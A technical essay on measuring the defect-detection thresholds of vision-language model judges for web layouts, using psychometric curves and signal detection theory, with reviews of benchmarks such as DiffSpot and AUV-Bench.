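A judge's average score on injected defects depends heavily on the sizes of the defects in the test. Suppose a judge has to pick the intact version of the pricing page from each pair, and it is right 51% of the time when the middle card is 1 px out of line, 55% at 2 px, 67% at 4 px, 90% at 8 px and 98% at 16 px. It would average 58% on a test with shifts of 1, 2 and 4 px, but 85% on a test with shifts of 4, 8 and 16 px. Neither average indicates the smallest shift the judge can detect.

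Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, estimates a threshold by varying one magnitude, fitting a curve to the answers and reading the threshold from the curve. The threshold is in the units of the stimulus. *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018), which describes a simulated psychology laboratory for AI agents, presents this as the main advantage over an average score. For example, a team that wants to catch 4 px shifts can rule out a judge whose threshold is 10 px.

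### The psychometric function

The curve that relates magnitude to the probability of a correct answer is the psychometric function:

P(x) = g + (1 − g − l) F(x), with F(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/a)^b)

Here x is the defect's magnitude and F is a Weibull function, which rises from 0 to 1 as the defect grows. The guess rate g sets the bottom of the curve, and the lapse rate l sets how far the top falls short of 100%. Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang (2020) explain in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process* that a and b describe the sensory mechanism, g describes chance performance, and l describes errors that occur even when the signal is strong.

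The invented judge has g = 0.5, l = 0.02, a = 6 px and b = 2. Its threshold, the shift at which it is right 75% of the time, is about 5.1 px. *Learning to Observe* (Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams, 2019) uses 75% because, with two options, it is halfway between guessing and perfect performance. The table changes one parameter at a time.

| Invented judge | 1 px | 2 px | 4 px | 8 px | 16 px | 75% threshold |
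|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51% | 55% | 67% | 90% | 98% | 5.1 px |
| a = 12 px | 50% | 51% | 55% | 67% | 90% | 10.3 px |
| b = 4 | 50% | 51% | 59% | 96% | 98% | 5.6 px |
| l = 0.15 | 51% | 54% | 63% | 79% | 85% | 6.7 px |
| l = 0.30 | 51% | 52% | 57% | 67% | 70% | none |

Doubling a doubles the shift the judge needs to reach any given score. Raising b makes the change from guessing to near-certainty more abrupt. With two options, g is 0.5 by design, so the experimenter can fix it instead of estimating it.

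A judge with a high lapse rate fails on some pairs however large the shift is. People lapse when they sneeze or press the wrong key. A VLM judge may misread the question, give an unreadable answer or favour one position. If it picks the first image in 30% of pairs regardless of content, and the experimenter shows every pair in both orders, half of those answers are right and its score levels off at 85%, as in the row with l = 0.15. Its threshold is 1.6 px higher than the original judge's, although a and b are unchanged. The experimenter should report l next to the threshold, because a clearer prompt may eliminate lapses but probably won't make the judge more sensitive to shifts.

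Estimating the lapse rate l requires some pairs with an unmistakable defect, such as a 32 px shift. Dolhasz and colleagues leave l out of their curve, a common simplification that can distort the fit. If the curve has to reach 100%, a careless error at 16 px makes sensitivity appear to rise more slowly than it does.

### Sensitivity and criterion in yes/no questions

When the question is "Has anything moved?", g is the rate at which the judge answers yes to no-change pairs, rather than 0.5, and it affects the apparent threshold. Suppose two judges share a = 6 px and b = 2 and never lapse. The first never answers yes to a no-change pair and reaches 50% yes answers at 5.0 px. The second answers yes to 30% of no-change pairs and reaches 50% at 3.5 px. It seems more sensitive only because it has a higher rate of yes answers when nothing has moved.

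Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that the judge has some amount of evidence for a defect and answers yes when the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the recall. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't distinguish faulted pages from clean ones, and a positive c means it is biased against reporting faults. Here are two more invented judges, with the same recall.

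| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 40% |
| d′ | 1.90 | 0.51 |
| c | 0.70 | 0 |
| Predicted recall at a 5% false alarm rate | 60% | 13% |
| Predicted recall at a 40% false alarm rate | 95% | 60% |

Judge A is far better than judge B, as the last two rows show. The theory predicts that judge B would find only 13% of the defects if a stricter prompt lowered its false alarm rate to 5%.

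The same pattern occurs in real models. Dong and colleagues cite a test of when to call a software tool, in which gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

For a yes/no curve, the experimenter can plot d′ against magnitude, calculating each value with the false alarm rate from the no-change pairs. A forced-choice score of 75% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95 if the judge has no position preference, so the magnitude at which d′ reaches 0.95 is roughly comparable with a forced-choice threshold.

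Prompts mostly change the criterion rather than d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested language models' judgments of texts under manipulations meant to make one answer more likely. The criterion moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where no condition had hit a floor or ceiling, while d′ moved reliably in only three of them. Over all 72 comparisons, however, the change in d′ was distinguishable from zero in 28. The separation between criterion and d′ is therefore approximate, and the criterion is a property of the model and prompt together.

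A judge may also be biased toward answering "no". Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing their question about tools to ask whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance to act came mainly from this bias, while the other twelve remained reluctant after the correction. For the pricing page, the experimenter could ask "Is a card out of line?" on half of the trials and "Are all the cards in line?" on the other half.

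The simple formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally on clean and faulted pages, which may be false for VLM judges. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on factual questions and estimated the ratio of the two spreads at 0.52 to 0.84, where equal spreads would give 1. With a ratio of 0.6, a single judge could have a d′ of 1.86 at a false alarm rate of 5% and 1.30 at 40%. A moderate difference in d′ between judges with very different false alarm rates may therefore be an artefact of the formula. If judges give a confidence rating with each answer, the experimenter can calculate recall at several cut-offs and compare judges at the same false alarm rate.

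The formula also fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Zero false alarms then become a rate of 0.1% with 500 no-change pairs but 1% with 50, and this alone makes d′ differ by about 0.8. A corrected d′ should therefore be reported with the number of no-change pairs. Difference lists and boxes need even more care, because a hit requires the right element while any report on a clean page counts as a false alarm, so the two rates measure different kinds of answer.

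### How many pairs

With 100 independent pairs at one magnitude, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 pairs for each combination of operator and difficulty tier for this reason. The 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either side of the score, and halving its width takes 400 pairs.

A fitted curve uses the data more efficiently, because every magnitude contributes to the threshold estimate. For the original invented judge, 100 pairs at each of the five shifts give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.5 px, or an interval from roughly 4 to 6 px. Estimating the lapse rate from the same data widens the interval a little. That precision is enough to distinguish the judge from one with a threshold of 10 px, but not from one with a threshold of 5.6 px. Asking about each of the 500 pairs in both orders takes 1,000 requests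 per judge and operator.

These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs made from the same page are not. If the middle card has a strong border on one page, its shifts are probably easy to detect at every magnitude. Suppose 100 pairs come from 20 pages, with five different cards shifted on each, and results from the same page have a correlation of 0.3. The 100 pairs then provide as much information as 45 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 5 to 7.4 points.

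The experimenter should therefore resample by page:

1. Draw 20 pages at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the copies of each drawn page together.
2. Fit the curve again and note the threshold.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the thresholds form the confidence interval.

A better way to compare two judges is to calculate both thresholds from each draw of pages and record the difference. This removes the variation that comes from some pages being harder for both judges.

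Despite this dependence, the same pages should appear at every magnitude, so that differences between layouts don't distort the curve.

### Fixed or adaptive magnitudes

In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter chooses the magnitudes in advance. *Perception of Line Attributes for Visualization* (2023) used it to measure the smallest differences people notice in the width, brightness and dashing of chart lines. An adaptive method chooses each magnitude based on the previous answers. In *Psychlab*, the difficulty goes up when the agent gets at least 75% of harder trials right, and down when it gets fewer than half right at the current level. Dolhasz and colleagues used QUEST, a procedure that picks the magnitude most likely to lie at the threshold, and needed only about 20 trials per person and image.

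Fixed defect magnitudes are usually better than adaptive methods for testing VLM judges. Adaptive methods make sense for people, who get tired and have limited time. With fixed magnitudes, the experimenter can put every pair through the locality check beforehand, send all requests at once and give every judge the same pairs. An adaptive method also tends to concentrate its trials near the threshold, which leaves little data for estimating lapses, and it can settle on a meaningless value if the judge doesn't get better at detecting the defect as it grows.

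A compromise is to run the doubling series on a few pages and then add magnitudes where the score changes fastest. For the invented judge, these would be 5, 6 and 7 px. The series should still include no-change pairs and at least one very large defect.

### Flat and irregular curves

Some judges don't produce an S-shaped curve. If the score stays near 50% from 1 to 16 px, we can conclude only that the threshold is above 16 px. If the score is near the ceiling at 1 px, the threshold is below 1 px. Fitting software may still return a precise number far outside the tested range, such as 43 px. Dong and colleagues report such values as bounds. They also warn that for 9 of the 21 models whose criterion they could locate well, the share of yes answers never reached one half, so the crossing point came from the fitted curve rather than observed answers.

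A plateau halfway up the detection curve can come from mixing two kinds of page. Suppose a judge detects shifts above 3 px on half of the pages and above 12 px on the other half, with few errors otherwise. Its average score stays at about 74% from 4 to 8 px, and a single threshold near that range describes neither half. Plotting the pages separately, or at least grouping them by layout, shows the mixture.

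A model can detect a larger change less often than a smaller one. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, asked models whether two images differed in contrast. Qwen2.5-VL-72B reported a difference in 20% of cases at distortion levels 30 to 40 but in only 8% at levels 40 to 50. Because of such reversals, they accepted a level as the threshold only if the model also noticed a difference at the next two levels.

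Their rule of requiring three yes answers in a row also protects against lucky answers. If a judge answers yes to 10% of pairs regardless of content, a procedure that goes up one level at a time and stops at the first yes has a 41% chance of stopping within five levels. With three required, this is very unlikely unless the same feature of the page triggers all three.

When a curve is irregular, it is best to report the raw score at every magnitude with its confidence interval, along with a measure of fit. A threshold from a badly fitting curve shouldn't be used in a ranking. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) compares how people and vision models respond to pictures that fall between a duck and a rabbit, and reports the deviance of each group's curves (lower means a better fit).

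### What a threshold applies to

A judge's detection threshold, such as 5 px, applies to one operator, set of pages, image resolution and prompt, so a reported threshold is incomplete without them.

The threshold depends on the operator, because a shift, a wider gap and smaller type change the screen in different ways. It may also depend on the direction of the change. Dolhasz and colleagues changed the brightness of one object in each of 300 photographs and fitted separate curves for brightening and darkening. An experimenter could likewise measure upward and downward shifts separately before combining them. Dolhasz and colleagues also estimated a separate pair of thresholds for each photograph, since an object's surroundings affect how visible a change is. A card with a solid border on a plain background probably has a lower threshold than a borderless one over a photograph.

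Resolution can affect the threshold in two ways. If the interface shrinks the screenshot to 60% of its width and the judge's limit is set by the pixels it receives, a threshold of 5.1 px on the received image becomes 8.6 px on the page. The model then divides the image into patches, and small elements may fit inside a single patch. *Do You See Me* (2025), which assumed 14 px patches, tested a model on two squares, one slightly rotated. When the squares were 7 px wide, the model failed to detect rotations of up to 4 degrees. Larger squares made the task easier, but a 1-degree rotation could go undetected even at 28 px.

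The wording of the prompt can change a threshold considerably. When Chen and colleagues' question named the type of distortion, the average threshold of four models fell by 38% for blur and 68% for banding (visible steps in a smooth colour gradient). A threshold measured with "Is a card out of line?" will therefore probably be too low for a judge whose normal prompt is "Review this page".

### Pixels or proportions

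Widening a 16 px gap by 4 px increases it by a quarter, while the same 4 px adds only 6% to a 64 px gap. For many properties, the smallest difference people notice is roughly a constant proportion of the starting value, called the Weber fraction. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026) cites Weber fractions of 2% to 8% for spatial and colour properties. At 8%, the threshold would be 1.3 px for the 16 px gap and 5.1 px for the 64 px gap, so a viewer would notice 4 extra pixels in the first but probably not in the second.

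To test whether VLM judges follow the same rule, an experimenter can widen both gaps by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 px and plot the results against pixels and then against percentage change. If the curves for the two gaps coincide when plotted against pixels, the judge responds to absolute size. If they coincide when plotted against percentage change, so that 4 px on the small gap is as easy to detect as 16 px on the large one, it responds to proportions. Pixels are the natural unit for misalignment, which has no starting value to divide by.

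Design rules are a poor substitute for either measure. *AUV-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for interface aesthetics, requires spacing to be a multiple of 8 px, or 4 or 12 px. By this rule, a 15 px gap among 16 px gaps is a fault, though few people may notice it, while a 24 px gap among them is acceptable. The benchmark's formula adds up the remainders when gaps are divided by 8, so 15 px gets a penalty of 7 and 17 px a penalty of 1, although both are one pixel from 16. Such a rule can check whether a page follows a design system, but its penalty doesn't measure how visible a fault is.

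### Contrast thresholds in multimodal models

Researchers have recently begun fitting psychometric curves to VLMs, and the closest precedent tests contrast rather than layout. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed eight small open models grey noise patterns and asked whether they could see one. They varied the fineness of the noise and used 160 contrast levels from 0 to 0.8. For each fineness and prompt, they fitted a Weibull curve to the share of yes answers and defined the threshold as the contrast at which the curve reached 50%.

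They then compared the models with the human contrast sensitivity curve, which peaks for patterns of medium fineness. Qwen2.5VL-3B's curve was closest in shape, with a correlation of 0.86, but its values were among the furthest from the human ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B's values were the closest, but its curve had a correlation of only 0.54. The curves had some predictive power. In the two InternVL3 models that the paper examines in detail, accuracy at classifying photographs fell most when the researchers removed the details to which the model was most sensitive.

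Each model answered 25 versions of the question. These versions replaced "pattern" with words such as "structure" or "motif", added words such as "visible", or changed the word order. The InternVL2.5 models' answers often changed with the wording, while LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers were more consistent. Some of the variation is reasonable, since "Is there a noise on the image?" is a different question from "Is there a design on the image?"

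The fitted curve has no guess rate or lapse rate, so it must start at 0% yes answers and end at 100%. A model that often answers yes to a blank image will therefore appear more sensitive than it is. Some of the differences between prompts, and perhaps between models, may be differences in criterion, meaning how readily a model answers yes. The contrast levels started at zero, so the data for calculating false alarm rates should exist. A study of CSS defects can copy the design, but it should include the no-change pairs in the analysis.

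### Human thresholds for comparison

No published study appears to have measured the smallest misalignment or uneven gap that people notice on web pages. The closest human data come from studies of vernier acuity, the ability to see that two lines are not quite aligned. In *The Relation of Vernier Acuity to Variations in Intensity and Wavelength*, Buabeng and Hammond (2026) define the threshold as the smallest detectable misalignment. They tested 15 young adults and found that the threshold didn't vary significantly with the colour of the light.

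Vernier studies measure angles, so comparing their results with web pages requires converting pixels to angles. At the viewing distance that the CSS standard assumes, about 71 cm, one CSS pixel covers roughly 77 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and a 4 px shift covers about 5 arcminutes. *The Optimal Retinal Locus for High-Resolution Vision in Space and Time* measured 75% thresholds with offsets of at most 19 arcseconds, about a quarter of a CSS pixel. Under ideal conditions, then, people can detect misalignments much smaller than one pixel on a normal screen.

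Those conditions are very different from looking at a pricing page, because the observers knew where to look and had only two bars to compare. *Idiosyncratic perception* placed the lines 6 degrees from the centre of gaze (about 280 CSS pixels) and adjusted the offsets to each person, using values from 0.3 to 10 arcminutes (about 0.2 to 8 px). A person looking at the page's heading might therefore miss a shift that would be obvious if they looked straight at the card. *Spatial localisation in autism* tested lines that touched and lines separated by a gap of 10 arcminutes (about 8 px). The separated lines are more like two neighbouring cards, though the cards are twice as far apart.

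The better comparison is to show people the same pairs as the judge and ask them the same forced-choice question, at a fixed viewing distance and zoom level. The experimenter also has to choose a viewing time, since the study of chart lines showed each pair for 200 milliseconds while Dolhasz and colleagues allowed 5 seconds. A two-option task needs many trials because half of all guesses are right. *Superior monocular visual function but compromised binocular balance in precision shooters* used 50 trials per vernier measurement for this reason.

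Dolhasz and colleagues outlined the changed object so that searching for it wouldn't affect the result. A web study could test both people and judges with and without an outline around the card. Like the red box that Sun and colleagues drew around defects, the outline would distinguish failing to find a defect from failing to see it even when shown where to look.

Comparing people with models also requires fitting the same curve to both and defining the threshold in the same way. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) compared how well a model and people judge which of two charts shows the stronger correlation. The original human study had defined its threshold differently, so the researchers refitted the human answers with the Weibull curve and 75% level they used for the model. Anyone who publishes human thresholds for web pages should therefore also release the individual answers, so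 that others can refit them.

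## What judges detect when shown both versions

*DiffSpot* provides the most detailed evidence on whether judges notice small changes between two versions of a page. Zhang and colleagues showed 13 models 3,900 pairs of screenshots that differed in one property, along with 500 no-change pairs, and asked for a list of differences. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found only 40.7% of the changes. The table shows eight of the models, ordered by recall. The other five found between 5.1% and 19.3%.

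| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All changes | False reports | Rough d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.5% | 38.9% | 22.7% | 40.7% | 1.6% | 1.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.2% | 36.4% | 18.6% | 36.4% | 12.8% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 32.5% | 18.2% | 34.4% | 8.6% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 30.5% | 21.8% | 31.2% | 0.4% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 30.5% | 12.2% | 30.5% | 0.4% | 2.1 |
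| Qwen3.5-VL-397B | 45.1% | 31.5% | 13.7% | 30.1% | 3.4% | 1.3 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 24.5% | 17.6% | 9.3% | 17.1% | 24.2% | −0.3 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 4.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 0% | 1.4 |

The test dates from May 2026, and no *DiffSpot* results appear to be available for models released since. Sun and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Argon, gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but on single screenshots.

All 13 models found fewer changes in each harder tier. Averaged over the models, recall was 32% on Easy pairs, 21% on Medium and 11% on Hard. Because every tier contains 100 pairs from each operator, the decline comes from the size of the changes, not from a different mix of properties.

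Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same overall recall, but GPT-5.4 leads by 7.6 percentage points on Easy pairs and trails by 9.6 on Hard ones. Which model scores higher therefore depends on the test's mix of large and small changes. Some of Claude's advantage on Hard pairs may come from reading text, since one Hard pair in 13 differs by a single character and Claude was the best of all the models at finding text changes.

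False reports matter as much as recall when most pages haven't changed. Suppose a team compares 1,000 pages before and after a release, and 50 of them contain an unwanted change. At the published rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro would find about 20 of the 50 and report changes on 15 of the 950 unchanged pages. Kimi K2.5 would find about 18 and report changes on 122 unchanged pages.

### What d′ adds and where it fails

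The d′ values in the table put Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they made fewer false reports.

This lead is uncertain. A rate of 0.4% is two false reports in 500 pairs, and a third would have lowered Claude's d′ from 2.2 to 2.0. The 95% confidence interval for the false report rate alone allows a d′ from about 1.7 to 2.8 for Claude and from 1.6 to 2.2 for Gemini.

A more serious problem is that a hit requires the right change, while any claim on a no-change pair is a false alarm.

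This explains how GLM-4.6V-Flash can have a negative d′, which would normally mean that it does worse than guessing. Suppose it reports a change on half of the changed pairs and is right about a third of the time when it does. Its recall would then be about 17%, as published. But it would report a change on 50% of changed pairs and 24.2% of unchanged ones, and those two rates give a d′ of about 0.7. The real figure is unknown because the paper doesn't give the share of changed pairs on which each model reported any change.

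d′ can overrate models that report almost nothing. InternVL3.5 made no false reports, so its d′ of 1.4 depends on the usual correction for zero counts. Kimi K2.5 found almost nine times as many changes but has a d′ of only 0.8. For *DiffSpot*, comparing recall among models with similar false report rates is safer than ranking them all by d′.

### Which changes models notice

Recall depended heavily on the property that changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87.0% of the "justify" changes, which redistribute the items in a row. Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of the text changes, and Kimi K2.5 found 58.3% of the opacity changes. At the other end, no model found more than 26.7% of the changes in gradient direction. The median model found 13.3% of the changes in corner radius and 4.0% of those in line height. (The 87.0% is the best model's result and the 4.0% is the median model's, so the two figures exaggerate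 the gap between the operators.)

Some of these differences are easy to explain. Moving a 300 px wide group of buttons from the left end of a 992 px row to the centre shifts it by 346 px. Removing an 8 px corner radius from a 320 by 200 px card changes fewer than 60 of its 64,000 pixels.

The median model found only 12 of the 300 line-height changes. This is more surprising, because an Easy edit changes line height by 0.20 em, which makes a five-line paragraph of 16 px text 16 px taller or shorter. The locality check may be partly responsible, since the pairs that passed it may contain a lot of short text, whose height changes little.

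By comparison, the subject of the page made little difference. Zhang and colleagues sorted the pages into 15 categories, and average recall ranged only from 18.2% for entertainment to 25.3% for portfolio sites. They conclude that recall depends more on what changed than on where it appeared. But pages on the same subject can be crowded or nearly empty, so it remains unclear whether models miss more changes on crowded pages.

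### Why pixel counts don't predict recall

Across the 13 operators, the share of the page's pixels that changed had almost no correlation with average recall (r = −0.08). Text and position edits changed few pixels but were relatively easy to find, while gradient and line-height edits changed more pixels and were among the hardest to find. The CLIP distance between the two images also had almost no correlation with average recall (r = +0.06).

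This is compatible with the steady fall in recall from Easy to Hard. The tiers compare larger and smaller changes to the same property, while the correlation compares different properties after averaging over the tiers, which removes most of the variation in size within each property. A gradient that changes direction can slightly alter every pixel of a large banner, while a moved label changes a few hundred pixels from dark to light. The share of changed pixels is larger for the banner, even though the label may be much easier to notice.

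Thirteen operators are also too few to rule out a relationship, since with r = −0.08 the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.5. The result does show that pixel counts are a poor way to equate difficulty between operators. A researcher could test whether pixel counts predict recall within an operator by analysing the 3,900 pairs individually, with the operator as a separate factor.

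### Not seeing or not saying

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty perceiving and naming the changed properties, but their test can't separate perceiving a change from reporting it. If a model leaves looser line spacing off its list, it may have detected nothing, or detected a possible change and left it out.

The prompt instructs the model to include every difference "no matter how small", but it also includes the instruction "Do NOT guess or make up differences". A model that is unsure about a 1 px change can follow the second instruction and omit the change, which counts as a miss.

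A comparison of two versions of Qwen3-VL, both with 235 billion parameters, suggests that reasoning helps. The ordinary version found 9.6% of the Easy changes and made no false reports, while the reasoning version found 30.1% and reported changes in 1.2% of the pairs that had none. The two versions were trained separately, so the difference may not be due to reasoning alone, but a model of this size can clearly detect more changes than the ordinary version reported.

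After the model has given its list, the experimenter could ask a follow-up question that forces it to choose between the images, such as "In which image are the lines of the first paragraph further apart?" The question would concern a change the model left out, and the experimenter would repeat it with the images in the opposite order. If the model is right in both orders far more often than the 25% expected from guessing, it could detect the difference but failed to report it. If it does no better than guessing, the experimenter could crop both images to the paragraph to check whether the model had trouble finding the right place.

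*DiffSpot* also reports no human baseline. The three volunteers who checked the grader knew what had changed in each pair, so their work doesn't show how many changes people would find unaided. People would probably miss many Hard edits too, such as letter spacing that differs by 1 px. The paper cites research showing that whether people notice a change depends on attention and meaning as well as size. A recall of 40.7% means that most of the recorded edits were missed, but nobody knows whether people would find more.

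### When a judge should ignore a small change

A program that compares pixels would get every *DiffSpot* pair right, because each changed pair differs in at least one pixel and the no-change pairs are identical. A VLM is useful here only if it can describe a change or decide whether the change matters.

*Beyond Pixel Diffs*, by Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *DiffSpot*, aims to determine whether a change matters. It covers visual regression testing, in which developers compare new screenshots with approved ones before a release. GPT-5.1 made one change to each page according to one of 37 rules, and people checked the results, leaving 9,906 pairs. Thirty of the rules produce meaningful changes, such as removing a button or enlarging a card. The other seven produce changes the judge should ignore, including small shifts, minor padding adjustments and slightly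 different type sizes.

If a card is 4 px too low, the correct answer on this test would probably be "no change", but on *DiffSpot* that answer would be a miss. The table gives results for some of the methods.

| Method | Reports a change when it is meaningful | Reports no change when it is minor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison | 100% | 0% |
| Pixel comparison with a tolerance | 97.9% | 6.7% |
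| SEN, trained on these pairs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| ICT-Net, trained on these pairs | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, untrained for the task | 79.4% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained for the task | 65.7% | 99.6% |

The two trained systems, which specialise in describing image changes, learned to separate the two groups well, but the general-purpose VLMs didn't. Both VLMs are small and old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

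A system may also score high in the last column because it can't detect minor changes. The score doesn't distinguish this from detecting a change and correctly judging it unimportant. Qwen2-VL-7B almost never reported a minor change, but it also missed a third of the meaningful ones. The trained systems received screenshots reduced to 512 by 512 px. On a 1280 by 720 px page, this shrinks a 4 px sideways shift to 1.6 px and a 4 px downward shift to 2.8 px.

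The study can't show how large a change must be before a model reports it, because the rules give no sizes in pixels. They class a change in alignment as meaningful but a "subtle" one as unimportant, and GPT-5.1 decided which changes were subtle. A team that wants its judge to ignore small shifts should set the limit itself, for example at 3 px, and test the judge with shifts above and below it. It should also ask separately whether the judge noticed the shift and whether the shift matters.

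### Choosing the better design

A judge choosing between whole designs can do poorly even though the differences are large. In *PerceptUI*, Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested models on the designer-rated pairs of app screens collected for UIClip. GPT-4V agreed with the designers on 51.6% of the pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 on 53.7% and GPT-5 on 55.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Their PerceptUI model, trained to imitate human judgments, reached 79.3%, so the designers' choices are at least partly predictable.

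Differences in taste probably explain part of the disagreement, as with UIClip's own score on these pairs, so the results reveal little about sensitivity to layout errors.

Bougie and colleagues also report results on WiserUI-Bench, a set of 300 pairs of interface designs. Each pair has a winner from an A/B test, a live experiment that shows different visitors different versions and measures which one gets more of them to take the intended action. The models had strong order bias:

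| Model | Right when the winner is first | Right when the winner is second | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% | 89.8% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 84.6% | 26.4% |
| InternVL-2.5-38B | 55.7% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

These figures imply that GPT-5 chose the second image in both orders on about 59% of pairs. When it chose the same design both times, it was right about 81% of the time. GPT-5 may therefore have had useful information about some pairs and chosen by position on the rest. InternVL-2.5-38B had a lower average accuracy over the two orders than GPT-5 (57.8% against 61.9%) but was right in both orders more often.

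Whether newer models have the same bias on pages that differ by a few pixels is unknown.

### Choosing the page with an injected defect

*AUV-Bench*, from September 2026, tests layout errors more directly, because the two pages in each pair differ only by known defects. The researchers changed the code of 660 web pages according to 13 rules, for example by moving one of several aligned elements or making the gaps between similar elements uneven. Each damaged page has one to six defects. A model receives the clean and damaged versions in random order, picks the damaged one, names the defects, and draws boxes around them. It later tries to repair the damaged page.

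The table gives results for the seven strongest models. A complete diagnosis requires the right page, exactly the right kinds of defect out of five (typography, layout, spacing, visual style and colour), and a matching box for every defect with no extra boxes.

| Model | Picks the damaged page | Complete diagnosis | Successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 24.7% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 19.4% | 65.5% |
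| Kimi-K3 | 83.8% | 15.2% | 57.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 81.2% | 2.9% | 70.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 79.6% | 4.1% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.5% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 60.8% | 0.9% | 34.2% |

Most of these models can usually tell which page is worse, a much better result than the near-chance choices on UIClip's pairs. But the two tests differ in several ways. Here the models are newer, the two versions have the same content, the models are told that one version is damaged, and the defects had to pass an automatic check that they were perceptible. The first column averages accuracy over the two positions, so a model that always chose the same position would score 50%. This average doesn't show how often a model would reverse its choice if the order changed.

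Stricter scoring explains part of the gap between the first two columns. Boxes need an IoU of at least 0.5, and a single missed defect fails the whole page. Claude Opus 5 gave a complete diagnosis on 37.4% of pages with one defect, 13.9% of those with two or three, and 1.7% of those with four to six. Because it failed on most pages with only one defect, a correct choice between two versions is weak evidence that the model can explain what is wrong.

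The judges were much less sensitive to defects when they scored each version separately than when they compared the two directly. Qwen3.8-Max picked out the damaged page 79.5% of the time when it saw both versions, but when it rated them separately from 1 to 5, its overall score was the same for 86.4% of the pairs. Qwen3.7-Plus gave both versions the same overall score in 83.5% of the pairs. A team that uses a VLM to rank two versions of a page will probably learn more by showing it both at once than by comparing separate scores.

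### Repairing a defect without seeing it

The models' high repair rates may partly reflect the extra information they receive in the repair task, which includes the page's HTML and their own earlier diagnosis. If nine buttons in the code have the same font size and the tenth doesn't, a model can find the odd one without looking at the page. Grok 4.6 repaired 70.0% of the pages and gave a complete diagnosis on only 2.9%, but this gap doesn't necessarily mean that it detected more defects than it could describe.

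The researchers tested this by removing the screenshots. Kimi-K3's repair rate fell only from 57.3% to 53.8%, and Qwen3.7-Plus's from 34.2% to 33.2%, so these two models evidently made most of their repairs using the code and the written diagnosis. Qwen3.8-Max depended much more on the screenshots, and its rate fell from 54.7% to 25.3%. A successful repair is therefore poor evidence that a judge would detect the same defect from a screenshot alone.

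On pages where the model had identified the damaged version and the right kinds of defect, including its diagnosis in the repair prompt raised the repair rate by 8.7 percentage points for Qwen3.7-Plus, 17.2 for Kimi-K3 and 24.2 for Qwen3.8-Max. Including a wrong diagnosis lowered Kimi-K3's repair rate by 17.5 points, so a judge's false reports can do more harm when they are passed to a repair model.

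### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have varied the size of a layout shift in pixels and asked a VLM to choose between the two versions. *AUV-Bench* has mild and severe defects, but its main results combine them. *DiffSpot* varies the size of its changes in design steps, but asks for a list rather than a choice. The closest precedent is the contrast study by Hernández-Cámara and colleagues.

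Claude Opus 5 picks the damaged page 91% of the time when the defects are perceptible, but the best model on *DiffSpot* lists fewer than a quarter of the smallest changes. Placing the middle pricing card 4 px too low could be either kind of defect, so the published results don't show whether a current judge would notice it.

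## What judges detect on a single page

A page that a model has just generated usually has no correct version to compare it with, so testing judges on single screenshots is closer to how people use them than paired comparison is. It is also harder, because any unusual gap or cut-off list could be a fault.

An older experiment suggests that giving the judge a correct version helps. Macklon and Bezemer (2025), in *Exploring the Capabilities of Vision-Language Models to Detect Visual Bugs in HTML5*, injected 80 bugs into 20 applications that draw on an HTML5 canvas, an area that contains only pixels and no DOM elements. The bugs included objects that were misplaced, invisible or the wrong colour. Another 20 screenshots had no bug. GPT-4o judged the screenshots with five amounts of context. It did best with the project's README file, a description of the bug types and a bug-free screenshot, and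 did worse when only the bug-free screenshot was left out.

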